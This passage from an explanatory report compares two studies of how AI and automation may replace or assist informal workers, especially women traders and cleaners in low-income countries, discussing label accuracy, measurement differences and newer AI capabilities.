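The result also describes countries, not workers. The language model was given only a country's name and did not classify tasks as formal or informal, so the result doesn't show whether an informal seamstress faces more or less replacement than a formal one.

### How accurate are the Atlas's labels?

Garg and colleagues tested their scores against data on the technology that firms use. In a World Bank survey of firms in 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya, country-specific scores were better than fixed scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was in 11 of the 12. The average error fell by 12.6 per cent. In Europe, adding country-specific scores improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. In both tests, the researchers predicted each country's results with a model fitted without that country's data.

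These gains come from differences between countries. After the researchers removed the averages for each country, industry and business function in the World Bank survey, the remaining variation in the scores explained almost nothing. The test therefore supports the claim that firms in Burkina Faso can automate less than firms in Poland, but it does not show that the Atlas is right about a particular job in Burkina Faso.

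Data on Claude use allow a test closer to the level of individual tasks. Across 95 countries, people used Claude relatively more for an activity where its Atlas score was higher. The link was weak for single tasks, at 0.02 standard deviations, and stronger for broad kinds of activity, at about 0.2. Both results cover only people who use Claude, so they have little bearing on market women.

The labels for replacement and assistance are the least reliable. When Garg and colleagues gave the same tasks to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without naming a country, the two models agreed on whether a task was exposed 75.1 per cent of the time. Among exposed tasks, they agreed on the labour label only 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three labels. Findings about levels of exposure can still hold despite this disagreement, but findings about whether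 technology will replace or assist workers need more caution, particularly since no test compared the labels with what happened to workers.

The researchers say that a task list developed for the United States can't capture every local difference in work, "especially in informal or locally organised work". They recommend extending the lists and checking individual labels against local evidence. For the women discussed here, this limit matters more than any of the tests, because the firms in the World Bank survey are very different from a woman's stall.

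### Why do the two studies disagree about assistance?

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find that jobs AI could assist are spread fairly evenly across rich and poor countries, while jobs it could take over are mostly in rich ones. Garg and colleagues find more replacement than assistance everywhere. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two teams count.

| | Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler | Garg and colleagues |
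|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI | All automation, including ordinary software and robots |
| Unit that gets a label | An occupation | A task in a country |
| What counts as assistance | An occupation in gradient 1 or 2 | A task in which technology saves labour while a person remains central |
| Light help | Can contribute to an occupation's score | Not exposed |
| Variation between countries | Only in the jobs people hold | In the task labels |
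| Result as a share of | Employed people | All tasks, or exposed tasks |

The cloth trader can get opposite labels in the two studies. Suppose software could replace her effort in one of her ten tasks, adding up the takings, and could either replace or assist her in another, handling messages. Garg and colleagues would record one substitution-only task, one balanced task and no augmentation-only task, and so find more replacement than assistance. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler would put her in gradient 1 and describe her job as one that AI is more likely to assist than replace. Both descriptions are right, because the software replaces her arithmetic and leaves her more time to sell.

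The two measures also use different denominators. Doubling the number of market traders in a country would raise the share of workers in gradients 1 and 2, but it would not change the share of exposed tasks in the Atlas, which counts every O\*NET task once per country, however few people do it. The Atlas's country totals therefore include the work of air traffic controllers and securities traders, which hardly anyone does in a low-income country.

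Tasks in which technology could either replace or assist workers make up roughly 45 to 55 per cent of exposed tasks, enough to reverse the Atlas's main result. In low-income African countries, technology could only replace workers in about seven tasks in 100, could only assist them in one, and could do either in seven. If people used it to assist workers in all seven of those, it would assist workers in eight tasks and replace them in seven, but if they used it to replace workers, it would replace them in 14 and assist them in one.

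Garg and colleagues describe this as a matter of how firms organise work, but in informal work individuals and families make the decision. An own-account trader is unlikely to replace herself, so AI will mostly assist her with the undecided tasks, provided she can get online. A husband who owns a stall may decide he no longer needs his wife to keep the accounts. She may be glad of the time or may lose her say over the money. For a domestic worker, the family that employs her decides.

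### What can AI do now that it could not do in early 2025?

The ILO's scores date from the start of 2025. As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long sequences of steps on a computer, such as comparing prices, filling in forms and following up on replies. Voice systems can hold a spoken conversation. Robots do more kinds of handling work in factories than before, but they still work best in places arranged for them. The table gives a judgement of what this means for informal work.

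| Ability | Informal tasks it touches | Likely effect on the ILO score | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Comparing suppliers, reordering stock, reminding debtors, applying for a permit or loan | Higher for traders | Suppliers and debtors who deal in person and in cash |
| Spoken conversation | Taking orders by phone, dictating accounts, asking for advice | Higher for traders, little change for others | Local languages, noise and the cost of calls |
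| Reading photographs | Totalling a paper ledger, identifying a crop pest, working from a picture of a dress | Slightly higher | The woman still has to spray or sew |
| Robots | Packing, cutting cloth, cleaning floors | None, since the index covers only generative AI | Price, electricity and uneven floors |

Small changes of this kind could move whole occupations across the ILO's threshold. Street food sellers have a mean score of 0.22 and a spread of 0.11, so the ILO counts them as not exposed. Suppose they have eight tasks, with ordering ingredients and handling payments scoring 0.40 each and the other six scoring 0.16. If agents raised the two higher scores to 0.70, the mean would be about 0.30 and the spread 0.23. Together these would exceed 0.5 and put the sellers in gradient 1, although the other six tasks had not changed. In the invented economy with 1,000 employed women, adding the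 80 street food sellers would raise the exposed share from 14 to 22 per cent.

Stall traders could likewise move up to gradient 2. A newer index might therefore show a sharp rise in women's exposure in poor countries. For own-account traders, this rise would mostly mean that AI could help with more of their paperwork, though news reports might describe it as a growing threat.

Clerical jobs would change more. In 2025 the ILO lowered some clerical scores because the tasks still needed human work, but agents can now do a good part of that work. A new round of scoring would probably raise clerks' exposure again, which would strengthen the argument for a white-collar bypass more than it would strengthen any argument about traders.

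Better robots alone would not threaten cleaners in the poorest countries, because wages there are very low. Suppose a cleaning robot costs $10,000 and lasts five years, or about $167 a month before repairs and electricity. A household that pays a cleaner $80 a month would have no financial reason to buy one, but a hotel in a rich country that pays $2,500 would have a strong reason to. This is consistent with the Atlas, in which 6 per cent of cleaners' tasks are exposed in low-income countries and 55 per cent in high-income ones.

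Much older machines can be a greater threat to these workers than AI. A $300 washing machine that lasts ten years costs $2.50 a month, so a family with electricity and running water may buy one and stop paying a woman to wash its clothes by hand. The ILO's index leaves out such machines because they are not generative AI. The Atlas covers them in principle, but its task list describes American laundry workers, most of whom already use machines.
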